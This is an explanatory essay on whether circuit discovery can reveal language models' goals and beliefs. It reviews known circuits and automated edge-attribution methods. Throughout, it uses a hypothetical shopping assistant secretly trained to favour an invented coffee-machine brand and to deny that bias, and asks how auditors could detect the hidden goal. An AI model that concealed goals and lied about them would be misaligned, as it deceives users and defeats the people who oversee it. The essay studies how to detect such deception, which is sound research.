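# Can circuit discovery reach the goals and beliefs of language models?

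## What a circuit is, and what a circuit for a goal would be

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out which computations produce a trained neural network's behaviour by studying the numbers inside it. In circuit discovery, one of its main methods, researchers look for the small part of a language model that produces a particular behaviour and try to explain what each piece of that part contributes. The method has worked best on short, narrow tasks, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Much of the interest in it comes from the hope that the same kind of analysis could one day reveal a model's goals and beliefs, regardless of what the model writes about itself.

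In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small models with most of their connections fixed at zero, and traced in full how one of them closes a quotation mark in Python code. The mechanism uses two neurons and two attention channels. In November 2025, in the first comment under leogao's AI Alignment Forum post of the same title, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how this would scale, since circuitry for "the high-level goals and principles used to make important decisions" presumably involves a lot more. OpenAI acknowledges in its blog post, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, that the path from low-level details to complex behaviours is long.

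It is reasonable to ask whether circuit discovery can reach a language model's goals, but doing so assumes that a circuit for a goal would be the same kind of thing as a circuit for a quotation mark, only bigger.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The field largely describes what happens next in the vocabulary of *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token's vector plus everything earlier layers have added, and a layer can delete something only by adding its negative.

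Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each head separately determines where to read from and what to copy. To determine where to read from, a head computes a query vector at the receiving position and a key vector at each position it can look back to. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. To determine what to copy, the head computes a value vector at each of those positions and writes the weighted mix into the receiving position's stream. A channel, in Kokotajlo's question, is a single coordinate of these query, key or value vectors. Without heads, a model could predict the next token only from the current one, so it could learn little more than which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

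The other layers are MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), which work on each position separately. Each neuron in an MLP takes a weighted sum of the stream at its position, passes it through a simple nonlinear function and adds the output back to the stream along its own direction. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit gives a token a higher probability of coming next. To write a longer text, the system picks a token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

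### A subgraph, relative to a task

A model's components form a graph, with each component as a node and each direct influence of one component on another as an edge. Edges can skip layers because every layer writes to the same stream, so a head in layer 2 can directly affect a neuron in layer 9. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) mentions options from whole heads and MLP layers down to single neurons. Node counts from different papers are therefore not comparable. A circuit of 26 attention heads is much more than twice the size of a circuit of 12 of Gao and colleagues' nodes, because each of those nodes is only a single neuron or channel.

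A circuit is a subgraph that is responsible for some behaviour. That is the definition in Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and most of the difficulty hides in the word "responsible". As Conmy and colleagues spell out, the researcher has to fix a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicits it and a metric before the search begins. Wang and colleagues studied which name GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, puts after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and similar openings. Here the right answer is "Mary". Their dataset came from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Their main metric was the logit difference,

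logit(Mary) − logit(John),

which averaged 3.56 over 100,000 examples, with the right name ahead 99.3% of the time.

For comparison, they also wrote a second set of sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name was correct. A clean prompt and its minimally altered partner form a contrast pair. In activation patching, the researcher copies a component's activation (its output on one particular prompt) from the altered run into the clean run. If the logit difference drops sharply, the component was carrying information needed for the task.

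So "the circuit for naming the recipient" is shorthand for the subgraph that accounts for a particular score on one set of prompts, compared with a set of altered prompts. Conmy and colleagues found that automatic search methods are very sensitive to the choice of altered prompts.

### Features and superposition

Heads and neurons may not be the right nodes. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues started this line of work on image-recognition networks. In *Zoom In* (2020), they proposed, as a deliberately speculative claim, that the basic unit is the feature. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, meaning a particular weighted combination of neurons, that stands for one understandable thing such as a curve or a floppy ear.

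They talked about directions because single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to more than one kind of thing. One neuron in the network they studied responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and nobody can reason about them one at a time.

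Superposition is a hypothesis about why some neurons are polysemantic. According to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, a network may store more features than it has neurons by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions but for exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones. Features stored this way interfere, because each active feature looks like faint activity in others, but the interference stays low as long as few features are active at once. A toy network with five features and two dimensions represented only the two most important features when all five were often active, and represented more when features were rarely active. The same paper calls it very unclear what carries over to real networks, and offers three working definitions of "feature" because its authors were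 not confident in any one of them. The essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out that researchers have observed polysemantic neurons and that superposition is one possible explanation for them.

### Reading, changing and tracing

Suppose a company trains a shopping assistant to favour Halden, an invented brand of coffee machine, and to deny any preference when a user asks. An outside team gets access to the model's weights. People might report any of three quite different results as "finding the Halden goal".

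The team might show that the preference is readable. It collects conversations that end in a Halden recommendation and others that do not, and trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the assistant's activations as its input. The probe predicts the recommendation well before the brand name appears. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because probes detect correlations and can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the output (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, gives an example from image models. Just before the layer with a dog-head detector, there are layers with detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe on those earlier layers will detect a dog head that the network has not yet put together. The Halden probe could likewise have learned to detect that the user wants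 a quiet, mid-priced machine, which would predict a Halden recommendation in an honest assistant too.

Or the team might subtract the direction that the probe found from the model's activations and show that the recommendations shift to other brands. That would be a causal effect, and such edits do work on large models. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which manual edits, based on an interpretation of the model's internals, changed its behaviour in predictable ways. But a direction that represents only the word "Halden" would also pass this test, because amplifying it enough will make any model whose training data included the brand start to mention it. The edit shows that the direction can influence the recommendations, but not what activates it in ordinary use.

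Tracing the computation is a much bigger job. The team would have to identify the components that register that the user is choosing what to buy, find where the preference for Halden enters, show how it outweighs what the model has stored about a rival's better reviews, and follow the result through particular heads and neurons to the logits. They would have to trace the denial separately. The quotation-mark circuit is a small example of a successful trace. One neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and the second to copy its type. The model could still do the task when Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the circuit's few nodes.

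Only a traced computation of this kind is a circuit. The other results can be valuable, and may be enough for an auditor to issue a warning, but they are evidence about different questions.

### Goals and beliefs

In this kind of analysis, a goal is an internal state that steers outputs towards one outcome across many different tasks. An assistant that only says "Halden" whenever someone types "coffee machine" has a reflex, because the behaviour is tied to one trigger. If it also softens a bad Halden review when summarising it, slips the machine into a wedding list and leaves out a product recall, it can be said to have a goal. The definition doesn't require the model to feel or want anything.

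A belief is an internal state that represents how things are and affects outputs. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that carrying information is not enough, since a state counts as a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, look for a mechanism that tags a sentence as true or false and then uses the tag in producing text. They require accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, each a matter of degree. They look inside the model partly because the usual external methods, such as paying people for accurate forecasts, don't work on a language model, which has no use for money.

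Others define belief from behaviour alone. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's criterion that a model believes something if it consistently says so when asked directly. By that standard the Halden assistant believes that it has no favourite brand, so the criterion is a poor one for finding hidden goals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) uses a more demanding behavioural test. If a model acts on a belief, a single hidden number should be enough to reconstruct its answers to many separate questions. The study tried this on screening for kidney disease, the bluffing game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. It found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measurements of such a number, especially in the more capable models. This is some reason to expect a belief-like state inside the model,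 but the test does not show where that state would be.

Different combinations of goals and beliefs can also produce the same behavior. An assistant that learned from faked reviews may recommend Halden because it wrongly believes Halden is the best machine on the market, even though its goal is just to be helpful. Another may have stored accurate information about the machine's faults and recommend it anyway. Their recommendations could match word for word, so we could tell the two assistants apart only by examining their internals.

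Models also represent the beliefs of other people. Suppose a character in a story, Anna, thinks her key is in the drawer, but the narrator has mentioned that her brother moved it to a coat pocket. To continue the story sensibly, a model needs some state that represents "key in drawer", and what it writes about Anna's next move depends on that state. The model is attributing this belief to Anna, though a careless reading of the definition would count it as the model's own. We can tell the two apart by checking which outputs depend on the state. It should affect the answer to "where will Anna look?" but not the answer to "where is the key?" The same distinction applies to goals. If a user asks an honest assistant to write a sketch about a Halden salesman, the assistant's activations will presumably represent enthusiasm for Halden, and a probe trained on sales talk may well fire.

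### Why a goal is harder than a name

Wang and colleagues chose their task partly because a simple algorithm solves it and because each sentence has one right name. All 20 tasks in Gao and colleagues offer a choice between two completions. No single token marks the Halden assistant's bias, so there is no obvious pair of logits to subtract. The bias could show in the order of a list, an unmentioned drawback, or a slightly warmer adjective, and hundreds of different replies would serve Halden equally well.

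The replies are also long. The model produces each token in a new run and reads back what it has already written, so part of the mechanism may pass through the text. Once the model has written that quietness is what matters in a coffee machine, it may go on to recommend the quiet Halden even if the goal plays no part in the continuation. A graph that ends at the logits for one token does not include this step through the text.

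A goal is also broad by definition, while researchers usually choose a clearly defined behaviour because, as Conmy and colleagues explain, a vague one gives them a mixture of circuits that is harder to interpret. The components that tilt a gift list may or may not overlap with those that soften a review. The assistant could have a few hundred separate habits with nothing in common except that they all promote coffee machines. In that case there would be no goal circuit to find, however goal-directed the behaviour looked. Olah and colleagues hoped that, with enough effort, researchers could break claims about a whole model down into claims about circuits. Results so far give little evidence about whether they can do so for goals, because researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to define and study, a practice Sharkey and colleagues criticise as "streetlight interpretability".

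Finding a contrast pair may be the worst problem. In the name task, researchers swap the names. Swapping "Halden" for another brand would change the topic of the conversation but leave the goal in the weights, possibly active on every prompt. Wang and colleagues note that replacing a component's output with its average over comparison prompts removes the information that varies among those prompts and preserves whatever is constant. A goal that is always active would therefore be preserved, and a search using this method would miss it. The team could instead compare the assistant with a copy from before the Halden training, if the company kept one. For a goal that nobody put there on purpose, it is unclear which copy to use.

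## Circuits mapped by hand

The name task has none of these problems, and in 2022 Wang and colleagues used it to trace how GPT-2 small gets from the prompt to "Mary". They worked by hand, which in this field means intervening to see which heads matter, guessing what those heads do, testing the guess and then moving one step further back in the model. Researchers have since automated much of the searching, but this circuit is still a standard example of a fairly complete account.

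### Naming the recipient

Researchers call the task indirect object identification, or IOI, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A model can solve it by finding the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that the circuit implements this procedure.

Wang and colleagues paired prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with altered ones like "When Alice and Peter went to the store, Susan gave a drink to", where no name repeats. Ordinary activation patching changes a head's output for every later component, so they introduced path patching, which changes it only along a chosen route, such as from one head directly to the logits, and holds the other heads at their original values. They started at the logits, found the heads with the largest direct effect, and then looked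 for the heads that feed those. The circuit is easier to follow in the opposite order, because information flows from the names towards the end of the sentence.

Two previous-token heads first copy information into the position of "went", the word after the first "John", recording that the preceding word was "John". Four induction heads use this record to attend from the second "John" to "went". Three duplicate-token heads attend directly from the second "John" to the first. The induction heads and duplicate-token heads add roughly the same information to the stream at the second "John", which is that this name has occurred before, and where.

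The model has to produce its answer at the last word, "to", so four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that information there from the second "John". Their output enters the queries of three name-mover heads and turns their attention away from "John". The name movers attend to the names in the sentence and copy whatever they attend to into the logits. On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the right name.

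The other ten heads fit the procedure less neatly. Two negative name movers attend to names and then lower their logits, which works against the right answer. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce the training penalty for wrong ones. Eight backup name movers take over if someone removes the ordinary ones. In total, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads.

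The evidence is better for some of these roles than for others. To check that the name movers really copy, Wang and colleagues passed names through the heads' weights and looked at which tokens came out on top. The name that went in was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, they asked whether the signal is about the name itself or about its position. They built sentences in which one kind of information was reversed or irrelevant and patched in the heads' output from those. The results came close to

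logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name,

where each term is 1 for the original signal and −1 for a reversed one, and the name term is 0 for an unrelated name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much. When they reversed both, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary" before. For the duplicate-token and induction heads, they list several checks that they had no time to run.

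When all heads outside the circuit were fixed at their average output on the altered sentences, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the behaviour. This figure slightly overstates what the heads do on their own, because the MLPs kept running throughout. The model can still do the task when almost any single MLP is removed, but it fails when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, and the paper does not explain what they contribute. It also reports sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, so the circuit is missing something.

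The account did predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence like "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John instead did not have this effect. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this trick without the circuit.

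The circuit is now so well known that an AI agent that seems to discover it may just be recalling it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a description of the circuit by GPT-5, which names the main classes of attention head but wrongly credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and the University of California, Berkeley.

### Copying, comparing and choosing a letter

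Induction heads appear far beyond the name task. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had already described them in 2021 in small models without MLPs. If a text contains a token A followed by B, and A comes up again, an induction head finds the earlier B and raises its logit. It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks B as "the token after A". Because the mechanism doesn't depend on what A and B are, it works on random sequences the model has never seen.

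*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) made a larger claim, that these heads play a major role in how language models of all sizes pick up patterns from a prompt without any change to their weights. It also notes that the term at first covered a loose cluster of behaviours. Later work supports part of the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all induction heads from models that were learning to predict artificial token sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters dropped to chance, and one with 3 billion did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads did little harm. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, explained how the mechanism forms in a simplified two-layer transformer. Only three of the directions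 in which training could move the weights account for its appearance. Researchers therefore understand this mechanism unusually well, at least in a simplified model, but its role in one task is a poor guide to its role in another. In the name circuit, for example, the induction heads point to the earlier "John", but the model does not then copy "went", the word after it.

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied a task that requires comparing numbers, not just copying them. They gave GPT-2 short sentences like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any ending from 33 upwards makes sense. Since there are many right answers, they added up the probability of all later years and subtracted the probability of all the others. GPT-2 averaged 81.7% on this measure. In the altered sentences, the war started in a year ending in 01, so years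 such as 1720 also made sense.

A few attention heads find the start year and carry it to the end of the sentence. The MLPs in the last four layers then make the comparison, and two of them raise the logits of only the years after the start year. When only these paths received the real start year, the model kept 89.5% of its performance. In one of the MLPs, Hanna and colleagues found no single neuron that performs the comparison, but the ten most important of its 3,072 neurons together approximate it.

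The circuit also works for price ranges. But given "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", GPT-2 small uses the same circuit and wrongly predicts a year after 1732. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism is somewhere between memorised facts and a general procedure for "greater than".

All of this work used a model with about 117 million parameters. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied the same tools to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, using exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers many subjects. When it has to answer with a letter, the large model gets 68% right, while the 7-billion-parameter version gets 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

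The team located 45 nodes (32 heads and 13 MLPs) that account for 80% of the total direct effect in favor of the right letter. Patching all of them at once recovered most of the model's performance. The most interesting are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer, say C, and copy it. They pick the label using information that other heads bring to the final position from the text of the right answer.

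Lieberum and colleagues then studied which features the correct-letter heads use. They could compress the relevant part of the queries and keys to three dimensions without hurting performance, and guessed that these dimensions encode "the nth item in a list". Consistent with this guess, changing the punctuation between the options made little difference. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed version recovered only a third to a half of the loss (the model's prediction error). With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The three dimensions apparently encode partly list position and partly the particular letters A to D. The team's short program describing the heads was only roughly correct.

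This study is good evidence that researchers can find the important components in a large model, but weaker evidence that they can say what those components represent. The team traced how Chinchilla turns an answer it has already selected into a letter. They deliberately did not study how it determines which answer is true, which is the part that matters most for beliefs.

### Two ways to add

The most complete explanation of a learned algorithm is for a network that only does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which becomes 13.

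The network turns each number into an angle. For a frequency *w* = 2π*k*/113, where *k* is a whole number, it represents the input *a* by the cosine and sine of *wa*, which is a point on a circle, and does the same for *b*. The attention and MLP layers combine these by standard trigonometric identities into the cosine and sine of *w*(*a* + *b*), the point reached by turning through both angles. The output weights then give every candidate answer *c* a score of roughly

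logit(*c*) ≈ Σ α cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

summed over five frequencies, each with its own weight α. For the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of 113, every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer the cosines disagree and largely cancel. With equal weights and the network's five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), the right answer to 55 + 71 scores 5, and its neighbour 14 scores about −2.

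This formula explains 95% of the variance in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies, the network's performance fell to chance, and when they removed all the others, it improved slightly. Knowing the algorithm also let them watch it form. The network first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. It started to get new ones right only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump known as grokking. The researchers measured the algorithm's strength in the weights and found it had been growing steadily well before the jump. Tracking how a goal forms in this way would be very useful, but the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still names grokking as the setting where this kind of measurement works most completely.

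Nobody designed the circular method, and the task does not require it. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that transformers solve modular addition with one of two algorithms, which the researchers named Clock and Pizza.

General-purpose language models learn to add while learning to predict text of every kind. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four of them (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". The circuit is simple in outline. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads bring the numbers and the operator to the final position, and the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer. The circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.96, where 1 is the full model's score.

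The MLPs are the messy part of the circuit. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough for correct answers, and most of them follow a rule that a person can recognise. One is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of all the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even or falls within a certain range. No single rule picks out 158, but many raise its logit slightly, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", and they sorted 91% of the important neurons into types according to these rules. Accuracy started at 95%, and removing one type at a time lowered it on the matching prompts by an average of only 29%, because the remaining types still raised the logit of the right answer.

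"Bag of heuristics" may not be the final description. Nikankin and colleagues chose the categories themselves and counted a neuron as a match if its pattern overlapped with the expected one by more than 60%. The models they studied also read a number like 226 as a single token, which rules out the digit-by-digit method taught in school. The researchers say that models with one token per digit might work differently. Their account also has something in common with the circular method. Other researchers had found periodic features in language models trained further on arithmetic, and a rule about even numbers is itself periodic. Nikankin and colleagues accept those features as one part of a larger mixture.

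Still, this is the result here most relevant to the Halden assistant. In these models, subtraction seems to consist of thousands of small tendencies that happen to favour the same answer, though it looks like a single skill from the outside. About 45% of the important neurons for each operator are important for that operator only. A preference for one brand could also consist of many small tendencies. The arithmetic team could check each neuron against every possible pair of numbers, but there is no comparable table of all the situations in which a shopping assistant might favour Halden.

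### The same circuit in other models

A circuit found in one model at one point in training could be an accident. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, studied this in Pythia, a family of models whose developers published 154 training snapshots of each model. They searched automatically for circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. The four tasks were the name task, greater-than, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, and "is" or "are" to match a subject. For the name task, they used a stricter contrast pair, in which the altered sentence ends with "Mary gave a drink to" and "John" becomes the right answer.

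Individual heads were replaceable. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept doing the task because other heads had taken over. To test whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total possible effect at each step of the name circuit passed through the expected class of heads. For example, they compared the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name movers with that of all earlier heads combined. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. They stayed stable once the circuit had formed, and they were also high in the larger models.

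So the procedure stayed the same even when the components carrying it out changed, though some details differed between models. The 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. In Pythia, heads resembling GPT-2's negative name movers help with the task by suppressing the wrong name. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task.

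The researchers tested the stability of the procedure only for the name task and only in one family of models, and they think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would behave differently. The finding is still encouraging for studying a small model and applying the lesson to a bigger one. But a list of the heads that matter can go out of date during training while the behaviour stays exactly the same, so relying on such a list to monitor a model is risky.

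### What the clean cases have in common

The tasks behind these circuits share a short template, a one-token answer (or a set of them) and a solution procedure simple enough for a person to write down. Much of this similarity comes from how researchers choose tasks and examples, and not only in the name task. Hanna and colleagues excluded years that GPT-2 tokenizes as a single token, Lieberum and colleagues used only six subjects in which Chinchilla does particularly well, and Nikankin and colleagues searched for their circuit using only sums that the model gets right. Well-known circuits also attract further studies. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returned to GPT-2 small and the name task, citing the single-token answer, the controlled template and the existing literature to compare with.

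All these choices are sensible, but together they mean that we can't infer from the list of successes how common clean circuits are. We would also need to know how often researchers tried a task and gave up, which they rarely publish.

Task choice is only part of the explanation. Subtraction has a short template, a one-token answer and a method taught in school, yet the language models still solved it with a collection of partial rules. A simple task therefore doesn't guarantee a simple mechanism. Training favored a compact solution in the one-layer network because it had a single task and a penalty on large weights, and without such a penalty it did not grok. A language model has far more capacity and far more to learn, and rules that are right most of the time may be good enough.

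The clean parts of these circuits are also mostly attention heads. Heads are easier to interpret than MLPs, because a researcher can see which word a head attends to and often guess what it is doing. In the name task, Wang and colleagues studied only the heads. Researchers who examined the MLPs, for greater-than and for arithmetic, found the computation spread over many neurons. The circuits may therefore look clean partly because researchers focused on the heads.

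The heads in these circuits mostly move information that is already in the prompt, such as a name, a year or the label of an answer. A preference for Halden would not be in the prompt, so it would have to come from the model's weights, as the rules for subtraction do. In that respect, the arithmetic circuit is probably a better guide than the name circuit to what a goal would look like.

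## Automatic search for the connections that matter

Wang and colleagues chose by hand which heads to test next, and this is slow even in a model with only 144 heads. If a preference for Halden is scattered across the model like the rules for subtraction, there will be far more components to test and no short procedure to guide the choice. Several algorithms can now automate this search.

Automatic search methods follow roughly the same plan. A researcher chooses a task with contrast pairs and a metric. An algorithm scores every edge by how much the metric depends on it and keeps the highest-scoring edges. The researcher then tests whether this circuit can do the task without the rest of the model. Conmy and colleagues automated only the search, so people still have to work out what each remaining component does.

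### Testing one edge at a time

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), for example, uses subject-verb agreement as one of six tasks for GPT-2 small. After "The keys on the cabinet" the model should write "are" or "have", and after "The key on the cabinet" it should write "is" or "has". The metric is the total probability of verbs that agree with the subject minus that of verbs that don't.

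In activation patching, the researcher saves all the activations from a run on the altered sentence ("The key"), puts one of them into a run on the clean sentence ("The keys"), and records how much the metric changes. Patching an edge from node *u* to node *v* changes only what *v* receives from *u*, like the path patching in the name task. Because *v*'s input is the sum of all earlier outputs, the researcher can replace *u*'s share of that sum while every other component still receives *u*'s original output.

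ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), introduced by Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works backwards from the output. At each node, it tries removing each incoming edge in turn by replacing the edge's value with its value from the altered prompt. It then compares the model's predictions with those of the intact model using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. If the removal increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays out. Otherwise, ACDC puts it back. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

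On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. It was less reliable elsewhere. Each removal is permanent, so later tests are run on a model that has already lost many connections, and in one case the order of the tests affected the result. Conmy and colleagues also tried ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, so the right circuits were known. It did poorly when it replaced activations with those from altered prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced them with zeros.

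The bigger problem is compute, because ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately. Since every node can feed into every later one, the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. A model with twice as many layers and twice as many heads per layer has about 16 times as many edges, and each run takes longer.

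### Estimating all the edges at once

Neel Nanda proposed a shortcut in 2023, called attribution patching, that estimates the effect of a patch without carrying it out. It uses the gradient, which gives the rate at which the metric changes when each coordinate of an activation changes slightly. A single backward pass, the same calculation that developers use in training, produces the gradients for the whole model. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). The score of an edge from *u* to *v* is

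score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · ∇ᵥ*M*,

where *z*ᵤ is *u*'s output on the clean prompt, *z*′ᵤ is its output on the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥ*M* is the gradient of the metric with respect to *v*'s input on the clean prompt. The dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the results. If *u*'s output changes by (0.5, −2) and the gradient is (3, 0.1), the estimated change in the metric is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

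Scoring every edge on a contrast pair takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there are. The algorithm averages the scores over many pairs and keeps the edges with the largest absolute values. Because it uses absolute values, the circuit can include edges that make the right answer less likely, such as those of the negative name movers.

On two of three tasks, EAP matched the circuits that people had found by hand better than ACDC did. This is odd, since EAP only estimates the patching effects that ACDC measures. When Syed and colleagues compared these estimates with the true effects in a small model that completes Python documentation, the correlation was weak (R² = 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect fit). A rough estimate may be enough to separate important edges from negligible ones. The comparison between EAP and ACDC may also be misleading, because the hand-made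 circuits used to judge them are imperfect. Running ACDC on only the edges that EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

A gradient describes what happens close to the clean activation, which can be very different from what happens further away. Suppose the metric depends on a single activation *x* through the function

*f*(*x*) = min(*x*, 1),

which rises with *x* up to 1 and is flat after that. On the clean prompt *x* is 2, and on the altered prompt it is 0. Patching lowers *f* from 1 to 0, so the true effect has size 1. At *x* = 2, however, the function is flat and the gradient is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 and drops it from the circuit, even though it carries the whole effect.

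The solution is to average the gradient over many points between the altered and clean values. In this example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. With only five evenly spaced points (0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2), the estimate is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, which is still large enough to keep the edge.

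Hanna and colleagues built this averaging, known as integrated gradients, into EAP and called the method EAP-IG. Its score is

score(*u* → *v*) = (*z*′ᵤ − *z*ᵤ) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇ᵥ*M*(*e*′ + (*k*/*m*)(*e* − *e*′)),

where *e* and *e*′ are the token vectors of the clean and altered prompts and the sum runs over *k* = 1 to *m*. They found that *m* = 5 was enough. EAP-IG blends the two prompts at the input, so the same few runs serve every edge. The activations inside the model don't have to change in a straight line as the input does, so the exact result in the example becomes an approximation. Another version blends the activations themselves, but its cost grows with the number of layers.

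EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as its metric, which plain EAP cannot. Plain EAP takes its gradients on the clean prompt, where the unpatched model's output is compared with itself, so the divergence is at its minimum and all its gradients are zero.

On the six tasks, circuits found with EAP-IG reproduced the full model's behaviour at least as well as those found with EAP, though circuits found with true patching effects were sometimes better than both. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) offers a second-order correction for remaining errors.

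### Positions and masks

EAP normally adds up an edge's scores over all the tokens in a prompt. If an edge scores +5 at one word and −5 at another, its total is zero, although it matters at both. An edge that scores 0.5 at each of 15 words totals 7.5 and outranks one that scores 6 at the only important word. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) ranked edges for the name task in GPT-2 small with and without cancellation between positive and negative scores. The top 1% of the two rankings differed by 17.1%. With the same ranking method on different samples of the data, the difference was only 3.9%.

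The method scores each edge separately at each position. It also scores connections between positions by estimating how a head's output at a later word would change if one earlier key or value came from the altered prompt. On the greater-than task, the resulting circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary ones and were about as faithful.

This requires each position to have the same role in every prompt. For prompts of different lengths, Haklay and colleagues divide the text into labelled spans, so that "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. A language model can write and apply the labels, and the circuits found with its labels were about as faithful as those found with human labels. But the prompts still need a common outline, and the Halden assistant's gift lists, review summaries and answers about product recalls don't have one.

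Scoring edges independently also underrates components that can replace each other. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, so both get low scores even though the model needs at least one of them. The backup name movers show that this redundancy occurs in language models.

Mask learning deals with this by considering all the edges together. Each edge gets an adjustable number *a* between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture

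*a* × (clean activation) + (1 − *a*) × (altered activation).

An optimiser adjusts these numbers while the model's own weights stay fixed. The aim is to push as many of the numbers as possible to 0 while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. The optimiser then rounds each number to 0 or 1, and the edges with a 1 form the circuit. The main drawback is memory use, since the optimiser has to handle the whole graph at once.

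### Comparing the methods

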